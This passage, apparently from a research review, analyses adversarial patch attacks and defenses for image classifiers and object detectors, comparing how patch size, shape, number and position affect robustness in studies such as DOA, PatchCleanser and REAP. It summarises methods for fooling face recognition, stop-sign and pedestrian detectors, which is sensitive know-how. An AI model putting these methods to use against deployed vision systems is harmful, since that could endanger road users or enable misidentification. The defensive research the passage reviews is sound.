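| xView, 50x50 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 25.3 |
| xView, 75x75 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 23.6 |
| xView, 100x100 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 23.2 |

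On COCO, adversarial training raised scores on patched images by only about four points at every patch size, and lowered scores on unpatched images by almost nine. On xView, the gain fell from 3.7 points for the smallest patch to about 2 for the larger ones.

The image content hidden by the patches explains only a small part of these low scores. Blacking out the 125x125 patches on COCO lowered the score by 8.3 points, while the adversarially trained detector scored 26.3 points lower than it did on unpatched images. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from differently trained detectors. SAC also makes mistakes, and Liu and colleagues found that a black square sometimes caused the detector to report a television.

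The baseline's results don't show how well resistance transfers to larger patches, because Liu and colleagues did not state which patch size they used to train it, and the training might have covered any of the three sizes. The results do show that adversarially training a detector can give little protection at any size, whereas DOA scored high on cropped faces and signs.

### Size tests from 2025 and 2026

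*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how patch size affects Feature Norm Clipping, a defense that involves no adversarial training. The defense limits the magnitude of a network's internal feature vectors, because patches tend to produce unusually large ones. It is not designed for a particular patch size.

The test used Faster R-CNN on INRIA, with the patches of Thys and colleagues. At the usual patch size, the defended detector had an AP50 above 53% against every patch tried, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. Zhang and colleagues then enlarged the patch in stages, up to 1.5 times the usual side length (2.25 times the area). At the largest size, an adaptive patch reduced the defended detector to about the same score as the undefended one.

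Two design choices make this result easier to interpret than the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues kept every patch at 300x300 values and changed only how large it appeared in the image, so larger patches did not give the attacker more values to optimize. They also tested patches optimized against the undefended detector. These patches hid just as much of each person, but the defended detector's AP50 stayed above 60% at all sizes. The collapse in AP50 under adaptive patches must therefore come mostly from their patterns rather than from how much of each person they hide.

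Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had quantified the effect of larger patches on defended models, although Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had already reported such figures in their tables. The size test by Zhang and colleagues does not establish whether patch adversarial training resists larger patches, because they tested a defense that limits feature size, which may fail for different reasons than adversarial training does.

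Models can also be trained on larger patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) optimizes attack patches with sides 30% to 60% as long as the shorter side of the person's box, then pastes them into training images at 75% to 90%, which makes their area more than three times as large on average. Its baseline tests also include plain patches in 11 shades of grey, to measure how much hiding part of the person affects detection. However, Li and colleagues found in their work on PBCAT that enlarging the training patch did not help against large clothing textures, and that the largest setting reduced resistance even to ordinary patches.

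## Eyeglass frames, hearts and other irregular shapes

Enlarging a square patch changes its area but not its shape. Tests with eyeglass frames, hearts, face masks and lines help separate the effect of a new shape from that of a larger area.

### The eyeglass-frame attack

Mahmood Sharif and colleagues introduced the eyeglass-frame attack on face recognition in 2016. The attacker optimizes a colored pattern inside the outline of a pair of glasses, prints it and wears the frames, causing the system to misidentify the wearer.

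Wu and colleagues tested a digital version of the eyeglass-frame attack on their ten-person face models, using 470 test photographs and the original frame outline. The attack works like PGD confined to the frame, but it starts from whichever of five plain colors raises the loss most. It also changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient instead of by a fixed step, and carries over 40% of the previous change as momentum. It ran for up to 300 steps.

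*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes two penalties that attackers often add when they intend to print a patch. The non-printability score measures how far the patch's colors are from those a printer can produce. Total variation measures the differences between neighboring pixels, which attackers try to keep small because cameras don't capture very abrupt changes accurately. Wu and colleagues left printability out of their digital test.

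The paper compared DOA with two defenses designed for changes spread over the whole image, adversarial training on faint noise and randomized smoothing. The best model trained on faint noise had less than 70% accuracy on unaltered faces and less than 40% under strong frame attacks. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image (1,000 in this test), classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Its accuracy was below 20% even against fairly weak frame attacks and often close to zero against strong ones.

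DOA was significantly more robust than both. Wu and colleagues published its accuracy against frames only as curves, but a later experiment gives a rough figure. In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues retrained the same type of network with DOA to recognize 100 people. Its accuracy against frames optimized for 200 steps was more than 70%, compared with 1% without DOA.

The noise-trained models did resist noise, so faulty training does not explain their failure. One of them kept 73.6% accuracy against noise of up to 8 levels, which an undefended model could not withstand at all. Wu and colleagues concluded that faint noise is a poor stand-in for physical attacks. Conversely, the DOA face model trained on 100x50 rectangles with the full position search had 1.1% accuracy under noise of up to 4 levels, compared with 1.7% for the undefended model. On traffic signs, DOA helped somewhat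 against the same noise. Resistance to rectangles therefore carried over to another strong, local pattern, but on faces it did not extend to weak changes across the whole image.

### The training rectangle's proportions

When training used enough PGD steps, models trained on 100x50 rectangles resisted frames about as well as models trained on 70x70 squares, which have almost the same area. This is somewhat surprising because the frames were more than 100 pixels wide. If resistance depended only on how much of the frame one training patch could cover, the longer rectangle should have had an advantage.

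The position of the training rectangles may explain this. The DOA search sometimes placed its rectangle over the eyes, where glasses sit, so the model may have trained on many faces with adversarial patterns there. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by keeping the training rectangles away from the eyes. The rectangle's proportions mattered more on traffic signs, where training with a square protected significantly better against stickers on stop signs than training with a 10x5 rectangle.

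### Triangles and a heart

Wu and colleagues also attacked their face and sign models using three other masks: a combination of triangles and a circle, a single larger triangle, and a heart. They concluded that DOA generalizes to a variety of patterns. They noted that the large triangle and the heart would look suspicious on a real face or sign, so these shapes test generalization more than they represent likely attacks.

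The heart covers 8% of the face image, or about 4,000 pixels, compared with 4,900 for the 70x70 training square. A typical heart of that area would be about 80 pixels wide and 74 high. It would count as unseen because it would not fit inside the training square, but the square could cover more than 90% of it. Good accuracy on such a shape is encouraging but does not require much generalization. The eyeglass frame is a harder test because much less of it fits inside a training rectangle.

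### Face masks on five networks

Tong and Vorobeychik, who had helped to develop DOA, reached a less favorable conclusion in *FACESEC*. With their coauthors, they retrained five face recognition networks with DOA and attacked each through three kinds of accessory:

- eyeglass frames, with a separate color for every pixel
- rectangular stickers on the cheeks and forehead, which together cover about 20% of the image
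- a cloth face mask printed with a grid of 16 by 8 colored cells, since cloth is too coarse for finer patterns

Each attack ran for 200 steps and used full knowledge of the network. Before retraining, every network had 6% accuracy or less against all three accessories.

Wu and colleagues had developed DOA for VGGFace networks. After DOA training, the VGGFace network kept more than 70% accuracy against frames and stickers, but it and three of the other networks had less than 30% against face masks. The exception was FaceNet, whose accuracy against masks rose from zero to 76%, although DOA helped it considerably less against frames and stickers. Tong and colleagues concluded that robustness to one type of perturbation does not generalize to others.

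For VGGFace, however, the masks' size could explain the failure even if their shape had no effect. A mask begins as a rectangle of 160x80 pixels, about a quarter of the 224x224 image, before the attack bends it to fit the face. In the size tests by Wu and colleagues, DOA face models were 24% to 44% accurate against square patches of about that area. A face mask also hides the nose and mouth, whereas Tong and colleagues put the stickers on less important parts of the face. They didn't report results for a plain mask as a control.

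Masks were also particularly effective before any DOA training. When 20 photographs had to share one pattern, masks fooled the undefended VGGFace network on 56% of images, frames on 23% and stickers on 9%. The mask attack had only 384 color values to optimize, compared with about 30,000 for the stickers.

Area does not explain the FaceNet results, because DOA protected this network better against large masks than against stickers and much smaller frames. The network may have learned to resist coarse grids but not fine patterns, or it may depend more on the eyes and forehead than on the lower face. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the three accessories differ in area, outline, position and fineness. Each network was tested on only 100 photographs, one per person, which is enough to establish the large differences but not small ones.

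### Certified resistance to other shapes

All the robust accuracies so far depend on how well the attacker searched. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) avoided this by training networks to resist square patches and then proving, for each image, which other shapes could not change the network's prediction.

Their proofs use interval bound propagation, which calculates a lowest and highest possible value for every number inside the network:

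1. Choose a patch position. Give each pixel value inside the patch the interval from 0 to 1, since the attacker can set it freely. Outside the patch, both ends of the interval equal the original value.
2. Pass the intervals through each linear layer, which has weights W and constants b, using the two formulas below.
3. Apply an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to both ends of each interval.
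4. At the output, compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class is still ahead, no patch at this position can change the answer.
5. Repeat for every position. The image counts as certified only if all positions pass.

For a linear layer, the formulas are

new midpoint = W * (old midpoint) + b

new half-width = |W| * (old half-width)

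where the asterisk is matrix multiplication and |W| contains the weights without their minus signs. Suppose a unit computes 2p - 3q + 1, where p is a patched pixel and q is an unpatched pixel with the value 0.5. The midpoint is 0.5 and the half-width is 1, so the output lies between -0.5 and 1.5. After ReLU, it lies between 0 and 1.5.

The intervals are usually too wide, because the method treats numbers as independent even when they come from the same pixel. If two units both copy the pixel value p, their difference is always zero, but the method gives it an interval from -1 to 1. Chiang, Ni and colleagues reduced this excess width by computing the training loss from the worst-case scores, which favors weights that keep the intervals narrow. A 5x5 patch has 784 positions in a CIFAR10 image, so they trained their largest network for that dataset on a sample of positions and checked all of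 them only at the end.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent for networks trained on squares of 2x2, 4x4 and 5x5 pixels. Each test shape has as many pixels as the training square, except for some rectangles, which have slightly more. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Pixels | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 91.6 | not tested | 92.5 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
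| MNIST | 16 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 46.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 |
| MNIST | 25 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 50.8 | not tested | 46.1 | 48.6 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR10 | 16 | 36.9 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 25 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 30.7 |

Chiang, Ni and colleagues called the transfer surprisingly good, with losses of no more than 5% in most cases on MNIST and no more than 6% on CIFAR10. This summary is generous for MNIST, where five of the 11 results for new shapes are more than 5 points below the result for the square. The 25-pixel line loses 27.3 points, almost half of the certified accuracy. On CIFAR10, only the 16-pixel rectangle loses more than 6 points.

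Rectangles do badly partly because Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried several combinations of width and length, some with extra pixels, and reported the worst result. They say lines do badly because lines overlap less with the training square. A 5x5 square can cover only five pixels of a 25-pixel line, but it can cover all of a regular 25-pixel diamond except its four tips. On MNIST, the diamond loses 6.1 points and the line loses 27.3.

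Overlap doesn't explain the results on CIFAR10, where the same line lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points. The drop may be smaller there because a thin line changes little in a photograph of a truck, whereas in an image of a digit it can look like a pen stroke and turn one digit into another.

These proofs are stronger evidence of transfer between shapes than the DOA tests, because no stronger attack can overturn them. But their scope is narrow. The largest patches cover about 3% of the image, and the CIFAR10 network trained on 5x5 squares classified only 47.8% of unpatched images correctly. Training with interval bounds also differs from training on patches found by PGD. Chiang, Ni and colleagues left patch adversarial training out of their comparison because it offers no guarantee and training on all possible patches would have taken more compute than they had.

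Designers of other certified defenses may need to know the patch's shape in advance. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), for example, assumes a square patch and says the defense can be extended to other shapes only if the defender knows them beforehand.

### Shape compared with area

The DOA results support a limited version of the claim that shape matters less than area. Models trained on rectangles resisted frames, triangles and hearts much better than undefended models did, but most of them failed against face masks and against squares covering a quarter of the image. The certified results also support the claim for compact shapes, since diamonds and parallelograms with as many pixels as the training square lowered certified accuracy by at most about 6 points.

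A patch's area alone does not reliably predict whether a model will resist it. A line and a square with equal area gave very different results on MNIST, and FaceNet resisted a large mask better than a small frame. For long, thin shapes, how much of the patch fits inside one training rectangle is probably a better guide than area, but it doesn't explain why the two DOA rectangles worked equally well against frames.

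A direct test of the effect of shape would attack one patch-trained model with patches of different shapes but equal area, centered on the same point and optimized equally hard. Wu and colleagues varied the size of a square in one experiment and the patch's shape in others, but they used different attacks for eyeglass frames and squares.

### Outlines chosen by the attacker

The masks used against DOA models were fixed in advance, and the attacker could optimize only the colors inside them. Chen, Li and colleagues later developed an attack that also optimizes the mask's outline (*Shape Matters*, 2022).

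Their patch is a polygon drawn around a center point O, with 36 rays that set the distance to its edge in different directions. To decide whether a pixel C is inside, the attack draws a line from O through C and finds the point D where it crosses the edge. The pixel is inside if the distance OC is less than the distance OD. A strict yes-or-no rule would give no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues used a smooth approximation:

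M(C) = (tanh(-100 * (OC/OD - 1)) + 1) / 2

This value changes smoothly across the polygon's edge, from about 1 inside to about 0 outside, so the attack can compute how lengthening each ray would affect the loss. It updates the rays and colors together and adds a penalty whenever the area exceeds a set limit. After 70 of the 100 steps, it stops changing the outline and updates only the colors.

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of shape by making the whole patch plain white and optimizing only its outline. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended networks had classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified when the area limit was 3%. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains the optimized outline.

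| Network | White circle | White square | Optimized white outline | Its convex hull, in white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 25.8 | 9.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 20.7 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 23.6 | 5.0 |

The optimized outlines covered about 2.5% of the image on average, and their hulls covered more than twice as much. A hull hides everything its outline hides, yet it causes far fewer errors. Most of the errors the outlines cause must therefore come from the misleading shape of the white region, not from missing parts of the object.

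Choosing the shape helps less once the attacker can also choose the colors. With patches covering about 0.5% of the image, the full attack fooled ResNet-152 on 52.2% of images, compared with 44.8% for the best attack with a fixed shape. At about 3%, the figures were 97.9% and 97.8%. Shape matters most when the patch is very small, because a larger patch fools an undefended network whatever its shape.

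Chen and colleagues also attacked four networks trained on faint whole-image noise. According to the full results in their appendix, optimizing the patch's outline helped much less against these networks than against the ordinary ResNet-152. For example, when the patch covered about 0.5% of the image, optimizing its outline raised the error of an adversarially trained ResNet-152 from 61.0% to 62.5%. That network already misclassified 36.8% of the images without a patch, so the attacker had fewer correctly classified images to target.

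They did not attack models trained on patches, because they considered patch adversarial training too inefficient for ImageNet and chose defenses that could handle images at that scale. But they also used the German traffic signs on which Rao and colleagues had trained patch-resistant models in 2020, so a smaller test appears to have been feasible. An optimized outline could be a serious problem for a DOA model, because the attacker could extend thin arms to places that no single training rectangle covers at once. The optimized outline could also make little difference, as it did for the noise-trained networks.

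Later attacks use more flexible outlines. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) says shapes made from a center and rays are too sharp and unnatural. Its method starts from circles and evolves smoother outlines by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) applies a similar search to face recognition with near-infrared cameras. It joins the corners of each patch with smooth curves and optimizes the shapes and positions of several patches together, without access to the model's gradients. *IAP* (2025), an attack with patches that people can hardly see, accepts any binary mask, so an attacker can replace the square with another outline without changing the method.

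## Several patches at once and scattered pixels

An attacker who can choose any mask can also split the patch into pieces too far apart for a single training rectangle to cover. This can defeat a model even if the total area stays the same.

Suppose a face classifier gives the right name whenever it can see either the eyes or the mouth, and the rectangular patch used in training is too small to cover both. No training patch causes an error, so training has little to correct. Two small patches, one over the eyes and one over the mouth, then defeat the classifier completely. Separate patches can also imitate features that belong together, such as a pair of headlights.

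A trainer could use pairs of patches, but the search for their positions becomes much larger. A 24x24 patch has about 40,000 possible positions in a 224x224 image, and two have about 800 million combinations.

### Stickers on stop signs

The best evidence on whether training with one patch helps against several comes from a test by Wu and colleagues. They used a 2018 attack by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues that spreads small rectangular stickers over a stop sign. The attack fills the stickers with random noise, then optimizes their colors until the classifier labels the sign as something else. Wu and colleagues ran it digitally on 40 images of stop signs, each 32x32 pixels.

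The table gives accuracy in percent. The noise-trained model is the best of several and was trained with faint whole-image noise that increased in stages to 16 levels. All the DOA models shown were trained with 30 PGD steps.

| Model | All 16 sign types, no stickers | Stop signs, no stickers | 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.7 | 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 25.0 |
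| Trained on whole-image noise | 97.0 | 97.5 | 57.5 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| DOA, 10x5, full search | 95.6 | 100 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| DOA, 7x7, shortcut | 95.8 | 100 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| DOA, 7x7, full search | 92.5 | 100 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 90.5 |

A single 7x7 square almost certainly can't contain the whole set of stickers, so this is transfer to an unseen patch. The result also holds across training settings. Wu and colleagues trained 16 DOA variants, using two rectangles, two position searches and four PGD step counts. After 1,000 attack steps, the variants' accuracy ranged from 71% to 90.5%, and even the worst did better than randomized smoothing.

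The differences among the DOA models are less certain. The 8-point lead of the 7x7 square over the 10x5 rectangle amounts to about three of the 40 stop-sign images. When training used 20 PGD steps instead of 30, the rectangle did better, by 85% to 79%. Averaged over all eight variants of each, the square leads by 84% to 79%. The 90.5% is also the highest of 16 results, so a new set of stop signs might well give a lower figure.

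Another problem is that all the test images show stop signs. A model that tends to output "stop" whenever a patch disrupts its classification would score well without having learned much about patches. Testing the sticker attack on the other 15 sign types would have ruled this out, but Wu and colleagues did not do so.

The attacker also had to keep the stickers where the earlier attack had placed them, so the result covers only one arrangement. An attacker who could search for the two or three most harmful places might do much more damage. Wu and colleagues didn't report the stickers' total area or attack the same signs with a single patch of equal area, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the number of stickers from the effect of their area.

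### Single pixels

If an attacker keeps dividing a patch into smaller pieces, it becomes single pixels scattered over the image. Researchers call this a sparse or L0 attack, where L0 is the number of changed pixels. The attacker can change only a limited number of pixels but can change each one strongly.

Wu and colleagues tested DOA against an early sparse attack that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2015. The attack uses the model's gradients to estimate which pixels would shift the prediction most, then changes those pixels. DOA models were more robust than undefended ones on faces and traffic signs, although the paper gives these results only as curves.

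Training on solid rectangles therefore also gives some resistance to changes in scattered pixels. On faces, the same training gave no useful protection against faint noise over the whole image. One possible explanation for both results is that DOA limits how much any small group of pixels can influence the model's answer, wherever those pixels are, but not how much weak changes to every pixel can.

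The sparse test is weak evidence for this explanation because the attack could try so few of the possible masks. In a 32x32 image, 64 freely chosen pixels can form more than 10^102 masks, compared with 625 for an 8x8 square. An attack that picks pixels by their estimated effect may miss combinations that are far more harmful. A certified defense would avoid this problem. Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported preliminary certified results for sparse attacks, along with proofs for other patch shapes.

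### Masks that a defender lists in advance

*PatchCleanser* takes a different approach, in which the defender must decide beforehand which shapes and numbers of patches to expect. The defense works with any image classifier and tries to cover the patch without knowing where it is:

1. Prepare a set of masks such that at least one of them completely covers any permitted patch.
2. Apply each mask to the image in turn and classify the result. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
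3. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer, leave it in place, and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If all these answers agree, return that answer.
4. If no minority answer passes this check, return the majority answer.

An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. No permitted patch can then change the final label. At least one first-round mask covers the whole patch and yields the correct label, so the first round can't produce a unanimous wrong label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second round because the patch is already covered. A wrong minority label fails because one of the second-round masks covers the patch and restores the correct label.

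The masks have to be larger than the patch. If neighboring masks are s pixels apart, a patch with sides of p pixels needs masks with sides of

m = p + s - 1

For a 32x32 patch in a 224x224 image, a 6 by 6 grid places masks 33 pixels apart, and each mask must be 64x64 pixels. Each mask covers about 8% of the image to remove a patch that covers 2%.

To allow for other shapes, the defender adds more masks. Rectangles that cover at most 1% of a 224x224 image range from a line one pixel thick to a 22x22 square, and each fits inside at least one of six larger rectangles. For example, a rectangle 6 to 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside a 12x83 rectangle. To allow for two patches, the defender replaces the single masks with every combination of two masks, and certification then requires a correct answer under every combination of four masks.

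The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 500 random test images from each dataset. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Permitted patches | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 96.6 | 68.2 | 92.6 |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 91.8 | 49.8 | 82.6 |
| One square, 2% | 95.6 | 63.2 | 91.2 |
| Two squares, 1% each | 89.2 | 45.8 | 76.6 |

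The last two rows have the same total patch area and differ only in the number of patches. The DOA tests did not include this comparison. Splitting one 2% square into two 1% squares lowers accuracy by 6.4 points on ImageNette, 14.6 on CIFAR10 and 17.4 on ImageNet, while doubling the area of a single square lowers it by at most 5 points.

Part of this drop in certified accuracy comes from the method of proof. A set of 36 masks has 630 pairs but 58,905 groups of four, and a single wrong answer loses the certificate. Four masks also hide more of the object than two. The true accuracy against two patches could therefore be much closer to the accuracy against one.

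A mask set built for one square patch gives no guarantee against two squares that are far apart, and according to the PatchCleanser paper, underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines the defense. DOA has no guarantee even against the rectangle it was trained on, yet it gave substantial protection against stickers its training had not accounted for. *CertMask* (2025), a successor to PatchCleanser, needs one round of masking instead of two but still relies on a set of masks prepared in advance.

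### Patches spread over the whole image

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is an attack aimed at this assumption. It optimizes both the positions and the contents of a patch's pieces, and spreads them so widely that no mask of reasonable size can cover them all. It also hides parts of the image during optimization, so that the remaining pieces still fool the model when a defense covers some of them.

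This second property was essential. He and colleagues also tried the older sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues on PatchCleanser. The stickers were spread out, but the attack failed because masking some of them destroyed the effect of the rest. DorPatch succeeded, and in some cases PatchCleanser certified the wrong label because the classifier gave the same wrong answer under every pair of masks. This is consistent with PatchCleanser's theorem, which applies only to patches that one of its masks can cover.

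The failure of the older stickers also makes the stop-sign result for DOA less reassuring. If those stickers stop working when a few are hidden, they may be a weak distributed attack. Patches built to work with pieces missing could be much harder for a DOA model to resist.

He and colleagues cite the training methods of Wu and colleagues and of Rao and colleagues as related work, but nobody seems to have tested DorPatch on a patch-trained classifier. Its success against PatchCleanser is not a good guide to how DOA would perform, because DOA doesn't need to find or cover a patch. There is still reason to expect DOA to struggle, because He and colleagues limit the strength of the changes so that digital versions of the patch are almost invisible and look like whole-image noise, which DOA failed to resist on faces.

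### Two patches on a traffic sign

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) tested three detectors, with and without adversarial training, on attacks that included two patches on one object. They used *REAP*, a benchmark that renders digital patches onto traffic signs in photographs. During training, they optimized a separate patch for each sign at a random location, using five PGD steps and starting from the patches of the previous epoch. For the tests, they optimized one pattern for each class of sign, which is closer to what someone printing stickers could do.

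The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of signs a detector found without a patch but missed or mislabeled with one. The signs belong to 11 classes that differ in shape and size, and patch dimensions are in inches on the real sign.

| Detector | Training | One 10x10 | One 10x20 | Two 10x20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 39.2 | 56.1 | 82.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | adversarial | 5.1 | 23.5 | 53.6 |
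| YOLOF | ordinary | 38.9 | 52.8 | 86.1 |
| YOLOF | adversarial | 12.7 | 34.7 | 64.3 |
| DINO | ordinary | 28.0 | 38.4 | 83.5 |
| DINO | adversarial | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

Adversarial training helped all three detectors against two patches, but only DINO, a newer transformer-based design, remained reliable. Adding the second patch raised the attack's success rate by 30 points against the trained Faster R-CNN and by almost as much against the trained YOLOF.

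These increases don't measure the effect of the number of patches alone, because the second patch also doubles the area. Together the two patches have about 58% of the area of a standard circular sign, the most common class in the test, so they also hide much of what is printed on it. A single 20x20 patch would have been a suitable control. Hingun and colleagues didn't state the size or number of the training patches, so it is unclear whether the pair was unseen in training. Adversarial training as a general method makes no assumptions about the number or size of patches, which they considered an advantage, but anyone who trains a particular model has to choose both.

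DINO's results also need some caution. In a harder version of the test with 100 classes of sign, the adversarially trained DINO missed or mislabeled 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 3.6% of signs with two patches. Hingun and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to some adversarial patches. The pedestrian detector of Chiang, Chan and Wu similarly scored higher when people wore patches of random noise.

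The two-patch attack was also not the strongest possible. With a single 10x10 patch, fitting the pattern to each individual sign raised the success rate from 5.1% to 16.0% against the trained Faster R-CNN and from 0.1% to 2.7% against the trained DINO. Hingun and colleagues did not report results for this attack with two patches.

How the signs were rendered also made a large difference. When drawn signs were pasted onto background photographs without matching the lighting, attacks with two patches succeeded on 98.8% of signs against the trained Faster R-CNN and 52.7% against the trained DINO. Faster R-CNN's partial resistance to two patches therefore depended on realistic conditions that weaken the patches.

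More recent benchmarks have not filled this gap. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defenses across patch sizes, attack types, adaptive attacks and ways of filling in a masked patch, but does not list the number of patches among the factors it varies.

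## Patches in new positions, on and off the object

A single square patch of the training size is still new to the model if the attacker puts it where no training patch appeared. In the clearest test of new positions, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained four models, each with a different way of placing the patches, then attacked every model with patches placed in each of the four ways.

As in training, the patch was an 8x8 square that avoided the center of the image. It stayed three pixels in from the top left corner, stayed at a random position, or moved during the attack after a search in one direction or all four.

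The table gives robust error in percent, so lower is better. The attacker had 33 attempts per image, three of 1,000 steps and 30 of 100 steps, and needed only one success.

| Dataset | Positions in training | Attack: fixed position | Random position | One-direction search | Four-direction search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Fixed | 3.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| Traffic signs | Random | 3.4 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
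| Traffic signs | One-direction search | 3.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Traffic signs | Four-direction search | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR10 | Fixed | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR10 | Random | 51.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR10 | One-direction search | 40.4 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR10 | Four-direction search | 27.9 | 39.6 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Only the models trained at the fixed position are tested here on patch positions they were not trained on. The other models could be shown a patch at any of the 336 permitted positions during training, and the searching attacks choose from those same positions. For these models, the columns therefore differ only in how well the attack searches.

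On traffic signs, the model trained with the patch fixed in the corner had 3.0% error there and 85.6% at random positions, while the model trained at random positions had 11.3% error at those positions. The contrast is a little misleading because the corner is a fairly harmless place for a patch on a sign. An undefended model had only 12.5% error there, compared with 95.4% at random positions. Training in the corner therefore lowered the error by about ten points in both cases, which was most of the error in the corner but little of it elsewhere. Even a model trained on patches of random colors, with no optimization, did better at random positions, with 69.2% error. Rao and colleagues suggested that position may matter more than content on this dataset.

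On CIFAR10, surprisingly, the model trained only at the fixed position has a higher error there (63.4%) than the model trained with the four-direction search (27.9%). Under a weaker attack, with 50 steps and three attempts, their errors are almost equal, at 12.7% and 11.1%. Both models therefore resist short attacks at that position, but the model trained on moving patches resists long ones better. Training on a patch that never moves may teach a model a narrow response to the patterns that the 25-step attacks used in training usually produce.

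The effect of a new position on CIFAR10 is also clearer under the weaker attack. When the patch moves to random positions, error rises from 12.7% to 35.3% for the fixed-position model, but only from 13.2% to 16.8% for the model trained at random positions.

### More steps or a better position

Searching for harmful positions during training lowered CIFAR10 error under the four-direction attack from 63.3% to 45.1%. But this search needs five forward passes through the network per step, and the trainer could use that computation for a longer attack instead. Rao and colleagues therefore trained more models with exactly 50 forward passes per attack. The table shows robust error under the four-direction attack for these models and the original ones.

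| Positions in training | Steps | Forward passes | CIFAR10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 25 | 25 | 85.1 | 93.9 |
| Fixed | 50 | 50 | 76.9 | 91.6 |
| Random | 25 | 25 | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| One-direction search | 25 | 50 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Four-direction search | 10 | 50 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| Four-direction search | 25 | 125 | 45.1 | 10.6 |

On CIFAR10, the best model was trained on patches at random positions with 50 attack steps. It beat the model trained with a four-direction position search and 25 steps, even though that training took two and a half times as many forward passes. A stronger training attack can therefore help more than a search for bad positions, if the patches already vary in position. On signs, extra steps did little for the model trained with patches in a fixed position, and its error stayed above 90%.

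Extra steps didn't bring the same benefit on the signs. Doubling the steps at random positions raised the error from 16.4% to 20.0%, and the one-direction search did best for the computation it used. The tables appear to give one trained model per setting, so a difference of three or four points may come from chance in training. Chance would need to have a larger effect to explain the 28-point improvement on CIFAR10. Rao and colleagues didn't report a model that combined 50 steps with the four-direction search. They expected better search methods to use computation more efficiently than their step-by-step one.

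A short test attack would have hidden most of these differences. With 50 steps and three attempts, the three original CIFAR10 models trained on moving patches have between 24.4% and 26.0% error under the four-direction search. With the full set of attempts, their error ranges from 45.1% to 63.3%.

### Positions that remain weak

Rao and colleagues also drew heat maps of where patches end up. They started the four-direction search 1,000 times from different positions, took ten steps each time, and counted how often the patch finished in each place. One set of maps includes every attempt, and another includes only those that changed the model's answer.

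A patch could succeed against an undefended model from almost anywhere outside the center. To succeed against the patch-trained models, it had to move to particular places, and many of the places where it settled caused no error. None of the 1,000 attempts succeeded against the model trained with the four-direction search, but that model may still have had weak positions. The attacks ran for only ten steps, and longer attacks gave the same model 45.1% error on CIFAR10.

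The maps are blank in the center because the attack could not place patches there. Training and testing therefore left out almost half of the positions where an 8x8 square fits in the image. A vandal may try these positions first, since the symbol or number on a traffic sign is usually in the middle. The results don't show whether training on patches around the edge helps a model resist one in the center. A fair test would also need a plain grey patch in the same place for comparison, because a central patch hides more of the object.

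An attacker who must use one pattern for many images does much worse. Rao and colleagues made universal patches aimed at one CIFAR10 class, each at a random position that stayed the same for every image. These patches caused 74.8% error in the undefended model and 9.1% in the model trained with the four-direction search, close to the latter's 8.8% error on clean images.

### Why a distant patch can affect a detector

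A detector gives a separate answer for each object, but a patch on a wall can still affect its answer for a pedestrian several meters away if the patch is within the detector's receptive field for that answer. The receptive field is the part of the image that can influence a given output.

In a convolutional network, each value in a layer depends on a small window of values in the layer before. The receptive field grows with every layer:

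new width = old width + (k - 1) * s

Here k is the width of the window and s is the distance in image pixels between neighboring values in the previous layer. Two layers with 3x3 windows at full resolution give a receptive field 5 pixels wide. Once the network has reduced its resolution by a factor of 32, as YOLO detectors do for their coarsest grid, each further 3x3 layer adds 64 pixels. Seven such layers add 448 pixels, more than the width of a 416-pixel image.

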